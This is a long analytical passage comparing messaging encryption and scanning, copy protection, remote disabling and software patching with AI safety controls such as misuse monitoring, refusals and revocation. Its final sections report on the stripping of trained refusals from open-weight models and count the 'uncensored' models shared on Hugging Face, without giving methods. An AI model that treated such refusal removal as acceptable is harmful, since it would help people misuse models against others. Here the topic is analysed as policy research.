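The small rise in 2025 does not show that detection recovered. Amazon's 1.1 million reports about AI training data exceed the entire increase. Reports of adults enticing children online also rose, from 546,000 to 1.4 million, partly because a 2024 law required companies to report them. In a letter to Senator Chuck Grassley, Meta (2026) said it had expanded its scanning of Instagram in mid-2025 and for a time sent NCMEC many duplicates. But Meta bundled its reports throughout 2025 and for only about ten months of 2024, which lowers the 2025 total relative to 2024's. Because these changes distort the comparison in both directions, the two totals are a poor measure of how much abuse companies were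 finding.

Souras considered Messenger's encryption the most probable cause of the 2024 decline. Facebook alone reported about 6.9 million fewer incidents, even after NCMEC adjusted for bundling and for some images that Meta had stopped reporting because they did not meet the legal definition. Bundling contributed significantly to the drop to 20.5 million reports, as Meta's letter says, but NCMEC had already excluded its effect from the 7 million figure.

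Encryption may not explain all of the 6.9 million drop in Facebook's reports. Google, X, Discord, Microsoft and the cloud company Synchronoss each sent at least 20% fewer reports in 2024, and Souras could not say why. Discord did not encrypt its text messages end to end (Raghavan, Ferraro and colleagues, 2026, *The Next Saga in the End-to-End Encryption Debate*), so something else must have reduced its reports, and that could have affected Facebook too.

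Meta's forecasts make encryption the more likely explanation. In a February 2019 briefing document, the company estimated that encrypting Messenger would have cut its reports for the previous year from 18.4 million to 6.4 million, a fall of 65%. The document became public in New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta, and BusinessWorld carries Reuters' account of it. IBTimes UK's *Unsealed Court Documents Reveal Meta Staff Flagged 7.5 Million Annual Child Abuse* (2026) describes a second internal estimate, from 2023, that Meta would lose 7.5 million reports a year.

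The 65% is a share of Meta's own reports, while the 19% fall covers every company, so the two figures are not comparable. The 2019 document implied a loss of 12 million reports, far more than the 6.9 million Facebook actually lost, while the 2023 estimate was close to the actual loss. However, encryption covered all of Messenger for only about half of 2024, so the loss over a full year may be larger.

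### What the missing reports were worth

It is harder to say how much protection children lost. NCMEC's *Data Insights* warns that its figures show only the level of reporting, not how common any crime is. Many reports also concern the same files. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies sent NCMEC in 2025 were unique.

Police cannot use many of the reports they get. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Meta often supplied too little information to give investigators leads, and that police closed 28% of Facebook reports and 36% of Instagram reports. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases New and Disturbing Information on Online Child Exploitation* (2026) states that where police gave feedback on Snapchat's reports, they found more than 80% unusable. Reports of many of the 6.9 million missing incidents would therefore probably not have helped police.

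Missing even a small number of cases would have mattered a great deal. A later version of Meta's 2019 document listed 2,215 cases that the company could not have taken to the police on its own initiative if Messenger had been encrypted: 600 of child exploitation, 1,454 of sextortion (blackmail over sexual images), 152 of terrorism and nine threatened school shootings. That is a tiny number compared with 12 million reports, but missing one conversation in which a teenager is blackmailed for money would do more harm than losing a million reports about one old meme. This kind of sextortion can run its course within hours, and Souras told Congress that NCMEC knew of more than three dozen teenage boys who had killed themselves after it since 2021.

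### When the law stopped the scanning

European Union law has twice stopped companies from scanning messages, without any change in encryption. The first prohibition took effect in December 2020, and reports about EU countries fell by about 58% (NCMEC, 2026) until the EU passed a temporary exemption that allowed companies to scan again. It is very unlikely that more than half of Europe's offenders stopped during those months, so the fall shows more clearly than the Messenger figures that the number of reports depends heavily on whether companies scan.

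The exemption expired on 3 April 2026, and this time the effect was much smaller, at least in Germany. Meister (2026) found in *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* that the federal police still received more than 10,000 tips a month, as they had before the lapse. Some companies may have continued scanning, or many of the tips may have come from public posts and other material that the prohibition did not cover. Messenger's encryption may also have reduced the effect, because Meta could already no longer scan those chats and the prohibition had less scanning to stop.

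On 23 July 2026 the EU allowed scanning again, until April 2028. AFP's *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers* (2026) notes that the new permission excludes encrypted messaging services. A company that had stopped scanning because of the law could then start again. Meta could not do the same on Messenger without removing the encryption or searching messages on users' own phones.

Apple planned something close to the second option. In August 2021 it announced that it would check photos for known abuse images as users uploaded them to its iCloud storage service. Privacy and security advocates objected so strongly that Apple put the plan on hold within weeks.

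### Banning people without reading their messages

WhatsApp has never been able to scan the encrypted messages on its servers, but it still bans millions of accounts. Its monthly compliance reports, which India requires from large platforms, list about 92 million banned Indian numbers in 2024 and 5.47 million in April 2026. The company bases bans on how accounts behave and on complaints from other users. If an account opened in the morning has by noon messaged 2,000 people who do not have its number, and hundreds of them have blocked it, WhatsApp can recognise a spammer without reading the messages.

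*Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) surveyed 13 people in spring 2021 who worked or had worked for online services, including WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Nine said their service used metadata, meaning information about an account or message other than its content. All nine reported looking at internet addresses, account names and how often an account acted, and using metadata against spam and bots. Only one reported using it against content about self-harm. Metadata may be less useful there because someone who encourages a friend to self-harm may send no more messages than anyone else.

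For the same reason, WhatsApp's bans are poor evidence that encryption leaves abuse under control. Behaviour patterns reveal people who contact many strangers, but a man who grooms one child over several months does not fit that pattern. One spammer who keeps buying new numbers also inflates the number of bans, as people with many accounts do at Anthropic.

Outsiders also cannot tell what a change in the number of bans means. WhatsApp banned 29% fewer Indian phone numbers in April 2026 than its 2024 monthly average of 7.7 million. There may have been less spam, or spammers may have learned to look more like ordinary users.

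Meta uses behavioural signals on a larger scale to keep suspicious adults away from teenagers. Its software combines dozens of signals, such as whether a teenager has blocked or reported an adult and whether the adult keeps searching for suspicious terms. In 2025 it identified more than 265 million Facebook accounts and 135 million Instagram accounts as potentially suspicious. Many of their owners must be harmless, but Meta can flag this many accounts because the usual consequence is mild. Meta makes it harder for these adults to find, follow or contact teenagers, and automatically disables an account only if it shows a number of these signals.

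Most of these signals come from the public side of a social network. In 2019 Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, warned that encrypting Messenger would be far worse than encrypting WhatsApp had been, because Facebook makes it easy for abusers to find children and then move to a private chat. But Meta can still examine searches, friend requests and public comments on Facebook when it can no longer read the chats. Measures based on these signals may prevent an abuser from reaching a child. If they fail, Meta has no copy of the conversation to give to the police unless somebody reports it.

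### When users report abuse themselves

User reports still work under encryption because someone in the conversation has the message and can choose to send it to the company. Pfefferkorn asked respondents whether their companies found automatic content scanning, metadata or user reports most useful against each of twelve kinds of abuse. User reports came first for nine of the twelve.

| Kind of abuse | Scanning | Metadata | User reports |
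|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment and threats | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Hate speech | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Self-harm | 2 | 0 | 6 |
| Copyright and similar violations | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Misinformation | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Phishing and malware | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Terrorism | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Adult pornography | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Bots | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Spam | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Grooming and enticement of children | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Child sexual abuse images | 7 | 0 | 2 |

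The three exceptions, at the bottom, are child sexual abuse images, where scanning was far ahead; grooming, where scanning tied with user reports; and spam, where all three methods tied. In *Why Encryption and Online Safety Go Hand-in-Hand*, Pfefferkorn concludes that encryption affects the detection of abuse images most, and that of most other kinds of abuse much less. The figures for Messenger, which Meta encrypted after the survey, support the first half of that conclusion. They are little help in judging the second, because NCMEC does not count harassment or hate speech.

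The "nine out of twelve" ranking is less secure than it looks. Three of the 13 respondents answered for small websites, each with fewer than 25,000 active users, where members can see and report most of what others post. Without these three, user reports come first for only five kinds of abuse: harassment, hate speech, self-harm, copyright violations and pornography. Scanning moves ahead for phishing and malware, and for grooming. With only ten respondents, one changed answer could reverse several of these results. Pfefferkorn also did not define "most useful", so one company may have meant the method that found the most abuse and another the method that made the fewest mistakes.

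User reports work well against threats because people report what somebody does to them, but they work badly when the sender and the recipient both want the material. Some people who receive child sexual abuse images do not want them, though, and better tools might produce more reports. Of the 12 services in the survey with in-product reporting, 11 let users report spam, but only eight let them report child sexual abuse images.

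### What Instagram shows about defaults

Meta never encrypted Instagram's messages by default, but users in some regions could turn encryption on for individual chats. In March 2026 Meta announced that it would remove the option on 8 May because "very few people" were choosing it, according to Engadget's *Meta is killing end-to-end encryption in Instagram DMs*. The company suggested that anyone who wanted encryption use WhatsApp.

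In *Built to fail*, Sifaoui (2026) objects that few people will use a feature that is off by default, hard to find and unavailable in many places, however much they value privacy. This is a good reason not to treat Instagram's figures as a measure of demand, but it doesn't show that demand was high. WhatsApp's two billion users got encryption without asking for it, so their number is no better a measure of how many people would have chosen it.

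Meta also had reasons to drop the feature that were unrelated to its popularity. The announcement came days before the end of the New Mexico trial, in which the state used encryption as evidence that Meta had misled people about children's safety. Raghavan and colleagues, who are lawyers, think the feature had little commercial value and could seriously damage Meta in court. Sifaoui points out that Meta could also scan the messages and answer police requests for them again, and that 11 days later a law took effect requiring platforms to remove intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request.

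In August a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to keep encryption off on Instagram for five years. The judge did not restrict encryption on Facebook, because few adolescents in the state use it. Meta has said it will appeal. *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026) reports that the new safety measures would apply only to children in New Mexico.

Defaults affect safety at least as much as they affect privacy. By 2018 Meta's WhatsApp had offered free encrypted chats for two years, and anyone on Messenger could have switched to it. Yet by its own count Meta still made 18.4 million reports of child abuse imagery that year, mostly from material that encryption on Messenger would have hidden. Evidently, many people who shared illegal images did not switch. Some were probably passing on a meme in outrage or as a bad joke and saw no reason to hide. The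 most careful offenders may well have left Messenger, but Meta could not count them.

Meta's reports fell by millions only when it changed the default for everyone, and it lost no users. If people who misuse AI behave the same way, small private chatbots such as Confer will draw relatively few of them from monitored services. A company as large as OpenAI or Google could give up far more monitoring by making ordinary chats unreadable by default. It would also find the change harder to reverse than Meta did on Instagram, because people value privacy more once they have it.

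### What is different about a chat with a model

User reports ranked highest in Pfefferkorn's survey, but they help an AI company mainly with harm to its own customers, because a chatbot conversation has no second person who could report the user. A parent who finds that a chatbot encouraged a child to self-harm can complain. A stranger who receives a phishing email can report it to the email service, but neither the stranger nor the service normally knows which model wrote it.

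Behaviour also reveals less on a chatbot than on a messaging service, because a chatbot user has no other users to pester, nobody to block them and no public comments. The timing and number of messages are unlikely to expose someone who asks three questions about making a poison.

An AI company that stops reading chats still has its models' trained refusals. Messaging companies had no comparable control, because they only deliver what people write. WhatsApp, for example, cannot block a threatening message because it cannot read the text.

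Refusals cannot replace everything that scanning did, because they prevent only what the model would have produced. A blackmailer who already has a teenager's photographs can send them without a model's help. But when misuse depends on the model's skill, as with writing malware, a refusal can stop the harm before there is anything to report. How much safety an AI company loses through encryption therefore depends heavily on how well its models refuse, whereas Meta lost its ability to scan Messenger no matter how good its software was.

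## What does copy protection show about locks and remote disabling?

Anyone who downloads a model can try to strip out its trained refusals. Record labels and game publishers have faced a similar problem for decades, because their customers also hold a copy of the product and can try to remove its protections. They adopted digital rights management (DRM), technical locks that limit how a buyer can copy or use a digital product. Two researchers have estimated what these locks were worth to the companies that used them, with results that seem to conflict. One found that music sold better without DRM, and the other found that DRM increased sales of new games, but only for a few weeks.

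### Music sold better without a lock

In 2003, someone who bought a song from Apple's iTunes store could copy it to an iPod but had trouble moving it to another computer. All four major record companies required such limits until April 2007, when EMI announced that it would drop them from its entire catalogue. Sony, Universal and Warner did not fully follow until April 2009.

The business scholar Laurina Zhang (2014) used this two-year gap as a natural experiment in *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail*. Zhang picked 900 artists at random from the 4,063 on the four companies' lists, left out albums too new to compare, and followed the monthly American sales of 5,864 albums by 634 artists.

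EMI's sales after April 2007 prove little by themselves, because the whole market for downloads was changing. Zhang therefore measured how much more EMI's online sales changed than the other companies' did:

effect of dropping DRM = (EMI after − EMI before) − (others after − others before)

The formula uses the logarithm of sales, so small differences are roughly percentages. By this measure, EMI's albums were about 22% ahead of the others before the change and 32% ahead afterwards, a gain of around 10%. The main estimate, which adjusts for each album's popularity and its physical sales in the same month, is also 10%. Other versions gave between 8% and 13%.

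Little-known albums gained the most. In the 2014 version of the study, albums that had sold fewer than 25,000 copies in their first three years gained 30%. The published version of *Intellectual Property Strategy and the Long Tail* puts the gain for lower-selling albums at 40%. Albums that had sold more than a million copies showed no gain, but the 2014 data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 32% to a gain of about 23%.

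Zhang attributes the increase in sales to people sharing unlocked songs with friends, who then bought more by artists they hadn't known. To test this, Zhang looked at artists such as Al Green, who had made albums for both EMI and another major company. Their less popular albums from the other company also sold better after April 2007. EMI's decision had not made those albums any easier to use or pirate, so the most likely reason is that listeners were discovering the artists.

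EMI chose to drop DRM, so something else at the company might have raised its sales. Its physical sales also rose, by more than 19%, although most CDs had no DRM to remove. But discovery could also explain the rise in physical sales, and EMI's online sales had not been growing faster than other companies' before the change. Amazon began selling some of the other companies' music without DRM in autumn 2007, which would make the measured effect too small. The study measures only sales, so piracy may have grown while EMI earned more.

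### A game's lock pays for about three months

Denuvo is a lock that publishers have added to many PC games since 2014. heise online's *Games* describes a study by William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, of 86 Denuvo games released on Steam between September 2014 and the end of 2022. Hackers try to crack such games by releasing versions that work without the lock. Volckmann found that neither price nor reviews predicted which games they would crack quickly, so he treated the timing of cracks as random and compared the revenue of cracked games with what they would have earned uncracked.

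A crack in the first week after release cost a game about 20% of its total revenue, according to WN Hub's *Cracking Denuvo protection in the release week results in a 20% drop* (2024). A crack after six weeks cost about 5%, and one after twelve weeks cost almost nothing.

Later cracks cause smaller losses because games earn most of their money early. KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release* reports that a crack reduced a game's revenue by about 19% in each week that followed. If that rate is constant, a 5% loss in total revenue from a crack after six weeks means only about a quarter of the revenue was still to come (5 ÷ 19 ≈ 26%).

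These figures are inexact because publishers rarely disclose sales. Volckmann estimated revenue from new Steam reviews and, for single-player games, the number of active players. The timing of cracks may also be less random than it seems, if hackers start with the games people most want to pirate and reviews don't capture that demand. Many players dislike Denuvo and believe it slows their computers, but all 86 games had it, so comparing them can't show how many customers refused to buy a game because of the lock.

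Publishers already treat Denuvo as temporary. TechSpot lists Ubisoft, EA and Square Enix among those that remove it some months after launch. KitGuru says publishers usually wait about a year, which is far longer than Volckmann's results justify.

Even three months may now be too much to expect. In late 2025 hackers found a general way around Denuvo, and the retailer Galaxus notes in its magazine that there is little reason to use the lock if a bypass is ready before launch day. Some players avoid this bypass because it gives a stranger's software deep access to their computers. But VGC's *Denuvo sues game hacker for releasing ‘cracks’ for 26 games* (2026) describes a hacker called voices38 who releases ordinary cracks as well. Denuvo sued in September, and voices38 replied that everything would "continue as normal".

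### How a temporary lock can help

Both studies can be right because the music was already available without a lock. Anyone could copy a song from a CD, so the lock on the download annoyed customers without keeping the song off file-sharing networks. EMI's former head of digital operations, Barney Wragg, told Zhang that no form of DRM had ever prevented flagrant piracy. A new game, by contrast, has no unlocked version until somebody cracks it, so Denuvo can keep it from pirates for a while.

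A hosted model's refusal to write an ordinary phishing email is like the lock on an iTunes song, because a fraudster can get much the same email from a model that anyone can download. Controls on the most advanced hacking are more like the game lock Denuvo, because only a few hosted models can do it. If open-weight models are about four months behind on average, as Epoch AI estimates, such a control might work for about as long as a good game lock.

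A game's revenue falls on its own, but a model that can break into networks is still dangerous after twelve weeks. A four-month delay therefore protects people only if software companies use it to find and fix the flaws that the model could exploit. A technical lock on model weights or chips could likewise be worth having even if it eventually failed, provided that defenders were ready by then.

### Why streaming outgrew music that people could keep

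By 2009 people could buy songs from every major record company without DRM and keep them for good. Most of the market has since moved to streaming services such as Spotify, whose subscribers lose the music when they stop paying. In the United States, streaming first earned more than downloads in 2015 (Fortune, 2016), and in 2025 it earned more than 40 times as much as downloads.

The later American figures in the table come from *Year End Revenue 2025* (2026) and the *2026 Mid Year Music Industry Revenue Report* (2026), both published by RIAA, the record companies' trade association. The worldwide figures come from the *Global Music Report* (2026), published by IFPI, RIAA's international counterpart.

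| Share of recorded music revenue | Streaming | Downloads | Vinyl, CDs and other physical formats | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2015 | 34.3% | 34% | Not given | Fortune |
| United States, 2025 | 82% | 1.9% | 12% | RIAA |
| United States, first half of 2026 | 82% | 1.7% | 12% | RIAA |
| World, 2025 | 69.6% | 2.5%, with other digital formats | 16.6% | IFPI |

The RIAA now counts wholesale revenue, so the 2015 shares may not be strictly comparable with the later ones, but that change could not explain such a large shift.

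Price probably explains much of it. In 2025 the average American premium subscription brought in about $55 at wholesale, while a downloaded song brought in 93 cents and an album $7.40. A year of streaming cost about as much as 59 songs or seven and a half albums. Someone who used to buy one album a month saved money by subscribing, and someone who bought three a year paid more but could listen to tens of millions of songs. After ten years, either of them would have spent the price of about 75 albums without owning any. Free, ad-supported streaming earned another $1.8 billion.

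Streaming is also more convenient, because a subscriber can play almost any song immediately on any device, with no files to store, back up or move to a new phone. Revenue figures can't separate the effect of convenience from that of price, and they leave out files that people bought years ago and still play. They are also weak evidence of how much people would pay to avoid revocation, because listeners have had little reason to fear it. Rival services offer mostly the same songs, so a customer who loses one account can usually open another.

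People who still want to own music mostly buy physical copies. In the first half of 2026, Americans spent $544 million on vinyl records and $103 million on downloads, at wholesale prices. IFPI describes physical formats as a way for the biggest fans to show their devotion, so these sales are a poor measure of how many listeners worry about losing access.

DRM survived in streaming after disappearing from downloads. Streaming apps lock the songs that subscribers save for offline listening, and stop playing them when the subscription ends. Few people object, probably because the lock doesn't stop them from doing anything they thought they had paid for. By contrast, EMI's customers had bought a song and then found they couldn't move it to a new computer.

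AI users who want a copy that nobody can take away have to give up more than music buyers did, because a download sounds the same as a stream, but a home computer can run only a weaker model than the provider's. If few listeners will pay extra to keep an identical song, few chatbot users are likely to pay extra to keep a worse model. Organisations with more at stake may decide differently, since a hospital that loses a model it relies on is in far more trouble than a listener who loses an album.

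### When a company disables something people have bought

Subscribers know that their access will end, but people react differently when a company interferes with something they thought they owned. In July 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* and *Animal Farm* from customers' Kindle e-readers because the company that had sold those editions did not hold the American rights. Amazon refunded the buyers, but the reaction was so hostile that Amazon's chief executive, Jeff Bezos, publicly called the deletion stupid.

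A student sued because the deletion had made their notes on the novel useless. In the settlement, Amazon promised not to delete American customers' books again except in a few situations, such as a court order, a refund or the need to protect devices from malicious code. The last exception caused little controversy, presumably because it protects the reader.

Video game buyers have made a similar complaint. In April 2024 Ubisoft shut down *The Crew*, a racing game that needed the company's servers to run, and everyone who had bought it lost access. The campaign Stop Killing Games responded with a European citizens' initiative, a formal request for new EU law. It collected 1,294,188 valid signatures, according to the European Commission's *14th valid initiative ‘Stop Destroying Videogames’ submitted to the Commission for examination* (2026). The organisers asked the EU to require publishers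 to leave games in a working state, so that publishers could not disable the games remotely.

On 16 June 2026 the Commission refused to propose such a law, saying that a legal requirement "would not be proportionate" (The Express Tribune, *Stop Killing Games campaign falls short as EU rejects proposal*, 2026). It planned instead to start talks by the end of the year on a voluntary industry code. According to Rodriguez-Amat's *Stop Killing Videogames* (2026), the Commission relied on existing consumer law and on publishers' right to decide how others may use their work. The British government had also declined to change the law.

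California may go further with a bill that, according to Rodriguez-Amat, would require publishers to keep games usable for three years after the last sale. A publisher that then discontinued a game would have to offer an offline mode or let players run their own servers, unless security or legal reasons made this impossible. A state Senate committee passed the bill on 29 June 2026.

The signatures show that many people resent remote disabling, but signing takes almost no effort, and most signers probably still buy games that depend on a publisher's servers. The campaign's demand is also narrow. It accepts that publishers will stop running old games and asks only that they leave something playable behind. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that providers must publish the weights of any model they retire. That would have pleased the users who missed GPT-4o, but it would make every retired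 model impossible to revoke. How much control providers kept would then depend on a security exception like the one in the California bill.

### Phone owners wanted a remote lock

Anti-theft locks on phones also disable a product remotely, and many owners welcome them. Apple introduced Activation Lock in September 2013 as an opt-in feature and later made it the default. When it is on, nobody can erase and reactivate the phone without the owner's password, so a stolen phone is worth much less to a thief.

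Police and city officials reported large falls in theft over roughly the next year.

| City | Fall in thefts or robberies of all phones | Fall for iPhones | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 50% | Not given | ITPro |
| San Francisco | 27% | 40% | Mobile Marketing Magazine |
| New York | 16% | 25% | WNYC |

The London figure comes from ITPro's *Smartphone kill switches cut phone theft rates in London*, which also gives 40% for San Francisco and 25% for New York as if they covered all smartphones. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *Smartphone Kill Switches Hailed As Phone Thefts Plummet* and WNYC's *Robbers Are Grabbing Fewer Smartphones* (2015) show that those two figures cover only iPhones.

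Some thieves changed targets. In WBUR's *iPhone Kill Switch Reducing Theft* (2014), New York's attorney general, Eric Schneiderman, noted that Samsung thefts had risen while iPhone thefts fell, and concluded that criminals had learned to pick devices without a lock. The rise only partly offset the drop in iPhone thefts, since total phone thefts still fell in both American cities. Minnesota and California then passed laws that pushed every manufacturer to add anti-theft features by July 2015, which left thieves with fewer unprotected phones to switch to.

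The locks may deserve less credit than officials gave them. Schneiderman and his counterparts in London and San Francisco had campaigned for the technology, and their before-and-after figures do not show what would have happened without it. Consumer Reports (2015) surveys also found a national decline in phone thefts, but the magazine warned that a change of method could account for some of it. Still, it is hard to think of another reason why thieves would have turned from iPhones to Samsungs at that time.

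A lock also stops deterring thieves if they can make money from the phone another way, such as by breaking it up for parts or sending it abroad. Phone theft has again become a serious problem in London, where police recorded about 80,000 cases in 2024.

Owners accept this form of remote disabling because they decide when to use it, and it hurts the thief. By contrast, Amazon and Ubisoft made the decision, and their customers lost out. Some AI controls resemble the phone lock. A company whose API key has been stolen wants the provider to cut off whoever is using it, as the victims of the French-speaking activist presumably did. The withdrawal of two Claude models in June 2026 was closer to the Kindle deletion, because paying customers lost access for reasons unrelated to their conduct. Customers are therefore likely to resist some kinds of revocation and ask for others, even when the provider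 uses the same technology for both.

### Sellers have a reason to keep locks that pay

The main weakness of comparing copy protection with AI safety is that DRM protects the seller's own income. If a crack costs a publisher a fifth of a game's revenue, the publisher has a reason to buy a better lock or sue the hacker. When an AI company's monitoring misses a fraudster, the victims bear most of the losses, and the company may even earn a little from the fraudster's subscription. The company also has to pay for the monitoring, and may lose customers who don't want their prompts stored. It may keep monitoring because of laws, lawsuits and concern for its reputation, but it will not see the benefit in its weekly sales.

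EMI gave up DRM and publishers drop Denuvo because the locks stopped being worth the money, even though they were meant to protect the companies' own revenue. Misuse monitoring protects only strangers, so companies have less financial reason to fund it and are probably more likely to drop it than the history of DRM suggests.

Usage revocation is in a stronger position, because providers need it to get paid. Any company that sells access by the month or by the token must be able to turn away customers who don't pay, and it can use the same account check to turn away someone it has caught writing malware. But the need to get paid gives the company no reason to look for that person.

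## Do safety features last in software that people run themselves?

A record company drops copy protection when it is no longer profitable. People who run software on their own machines can lose a protection more easily, because nobody makes them keep it. Some neglect to install the updates that keep it working, and others remove it on purpose. The owner of a mail server gains nothing from a security hole, so the recorded failures in ordinary software mostly come from neglect. Some users of AI models also deliberately avoid safety features, because they object to the refusals.

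### Three weeks to protect most mail servers

Companies can run Microsoft's Exchange mail software on their own servers or use Exchange Online, which Microsoft runs for them. Attackers were already exploiting four flaws in the self-hosted version, together called ProxyLogon, when Microsoft released emergency fixes on 2 March 2021. Microsoft (2021) said the flaws did not affect Exchange Online, so its customers had nothing to install unless they also ran their own Exchange server.

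About 400,000 self-hosted servers on the internet needed the fixes. Vumetric's *Microsoft* (2021) reports that more than 100,000 still lacked them a week after their release, about 82,000 after 12 days and about 30,000 after 20 days. Duo gives two lower counts for the twelfth day, 69,548 from the security firm RiskIQ and 62,018 from Kryptos Logic, which looked for only one of the four flaws. By any of these counts, most administrators acted quickly, but roughly one server in 13 was still open to attack after 20 days.

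This shows how long a fix takes to reach everyone when thousands of separate organisations have to install it. It doesn't directly compare patching speeds, because Exchange Online never had the flaws. If a flaw had affected both versions, Microsoft could have repaired its own servers without waiting for any customer.

Owners of old software may have no fix to install. According to *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026), two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, set off mass patching worldwide in October 2026. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* lists official fixes for PHP 8.2 to 8.5, but none for 8.1 and older. The owner of a site on PHP 8.1 had to upgrade, which can break the site's code, or find an unofficial fix.

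Even site owners who patched promptly were exposed at first. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the first attempted attacks came on 17 October, four days before the fixes, and that mass activity began shortly after them. Much of that activity was probably attackers searching for vulnerable sites, because SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* found no wave of successful attacks by late October. Slow patching leaves people at risk, but attackers don't always exploit it.

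### Updates that install themselves

Self-hosted software can avoid most of this delay by updating itself. WordPress, which runs many self-hosted websites, has installed minor security releases automatically since 2013 unless the owner turns the feature off. In January 2017 its developers fixed a flaw that let strangers rewrite a site's pages. They didn't disclose it for about a week, while the update spread to millions of sites, mostly without any action by their owners. After the disclosure, attackers defaced more than a million pages on sites that had not updated.

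Microsoft also resorted to automatic protection during the Exchange attacks, updating its antivirus program, Defender, to shield Exchange servers that nobody had patched. Security Affairs' *92% of worldwide Microsoft Exchange IPs are now patched or mitigated* counts shielded servers along with patched ones, so some of the protection that seemed to come from diligent administrators in the third week may have come from Microsoft.

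Programs for running AI models need security fixes too. Ollama is a popular free program for running open-weight models on a home computer or a company server. In May 2026 the security company Cyera disclosed a flaw that let an outsider without a password read an Ollama server's memory, which could contain other users' conversations. NewMaxx (2026), in *Ollama Bleeding Llama and Windows Auto-Update RCE*, notes that a fix had been available since 25 February, almost ten weeks earlier, but advises Windows users to turn off automatic updates because the updater had unfixed flaws of its own.

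An automatic updater also lets its maker change the software on a user's machine. A buyer who wants AI that no company can alter therefore has a reason to disable the updater, but then loses the security fixes it delivers. Updating a program like Ollama does not change the model's weights, so the model's refusals stay the same.

### How many altered models are there?

Researchers at the University of Waterloo and the research group FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight language models and defeated the built-in safeguards of all of them, according to the university's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026). This used to take expertise, but the Financial Times removed a Meta model's refusals in under ten minutes with a free tool and no specialist hardware, according to its report in The Irish Times, *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in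 minutes* (2026).

Several studies have counted the altered models shared on Hugging Face, using different definitions. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May, McKenzie and colleagues, 2026), a study by the security company 10a Labs, looked for models whose makers had intentionally removed the refusals, and counted repackaged copies separately. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) searched for words such as "uncensored". It also searched for "roleplay", which probably brought in some models that refuse normally. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) used software to infer from each model's ancestry and training data whether it would refuse. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), an NPR report, gives the number that Hugging Face lists under one popular method.

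| Source | What it counts | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Models without effective refusals, altered or not | To about March 2025 | 11,598 |
| Sokhansanj | Model pages matching the search words | To September 2025 | 8,608 |
| Garcia and colleagues | Original altered models | January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 |
| Garcia and colleagues | Repackaged copies of altered models | January 2024 to March 2026 | 8,164 |
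| WYSU | Models altered by one method | May 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 |
| The Irish Times | Models made with one tool, according to its creator | To May 2026 | Over 3,500 |

The counts overlap, so they can't be added together. The newest systematic count is by Garcia and colleagues, but they used a language model to sort 17,727 candidates and did not have people check its decisions. The growth is less doubtful than the totals. Garcia and colleagues found that people published about 89 original altered models a month before an easy-to-use tool appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

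Copies keep altered models available after the originals disappear. Each original had an average of 2.4 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers. Many different hobbyists make the originals, and 61% of them published only one, while three accounts produced 52% of the copies. A website that wanted to make altered models harder to find would therefore achieve more by acting against a few prolific copiers than against a thousand makers. One of the three accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but Garcia and colleagues expect copies of its models to survive elsewhere.

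### About one download in fifty

Altered models make up a small share of what people download. The models in Sokhansanj's study had 43.1 million downloads by September 2025, slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. The altered models' downloads are equal to about 2% of that total.

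The true share could be higher or lower. Longpre and colleagues count a user at most once a day for each model, while Sokhansanj's figure includes all repeat downloads, which makes the share look too large. But the 2.2 billion also includes image models, speech models and small programs that classify text, so the altered share must be higher among language models that people chat with. Hugging Face also had no download figures for almost a tenth of the altered models.

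Use appears far wider in Lin and colleagues' data, where models averaged 15,461 downloads each, or about 179 million in all. However, seven of the ten most downloaded models, which account for about 40% of the total, were original releases, such as Mistral-7B and GPT-J, that nobody had altered to remove refusals. Many people probably downloaded these simply because they were among the best small models of their day.

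Download figures don't show how many people use a model. One person may download the same model onto three computers, and one downloaded copy may serve thousands of customers through a website. The tool's creator claims that models made with it have been downloaded 13 million times. That figure has the same limits, and nobody independent has confirmed it.

### Who uses altered models, and for what

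Makers' descriptions of their models suggest that sex is a much more common purpose than crime. Lin and colleagues grouped the models by keywords in these descriptions, and a model could fall into several groups. The largest group, with 5,056 models, offered uncensored content in general. Another 3,446 were for explicit role-play and 2,369 for explicit stories. Only 413 were for offensive cybersecurity, which includes work by both criminals and professionals hired to test companies' defences.

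Software built on altered models shows a similar mixture. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 such projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. General chatbots made up 37%, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing tools another 16%. Altered models can be useful for processing documents because a lawyer or police officer may need a summary of a violent crime report that an unaltered model might refuse to write. The study classed 411 projects, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, but its definition covers anything designed to exploit the lack of safeguards. Only nine projects were dedicated malware generators. Few of the projects seem popular. They averaged about seven stars each, which GitHub users give to projects they want to bookmark.

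Some of the use is commercial. Lin and colleagues identified 52 websites offering services based on uncensored models. One, the companion service Muah.AI, reportedly had more than 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Venice, which sells private AI, commissioned an altered version of a Mistral model, and hobbyists made 73 copies of it. Established marketplaces mostly avoid uncensored models. Sokhansanj found one among the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025.

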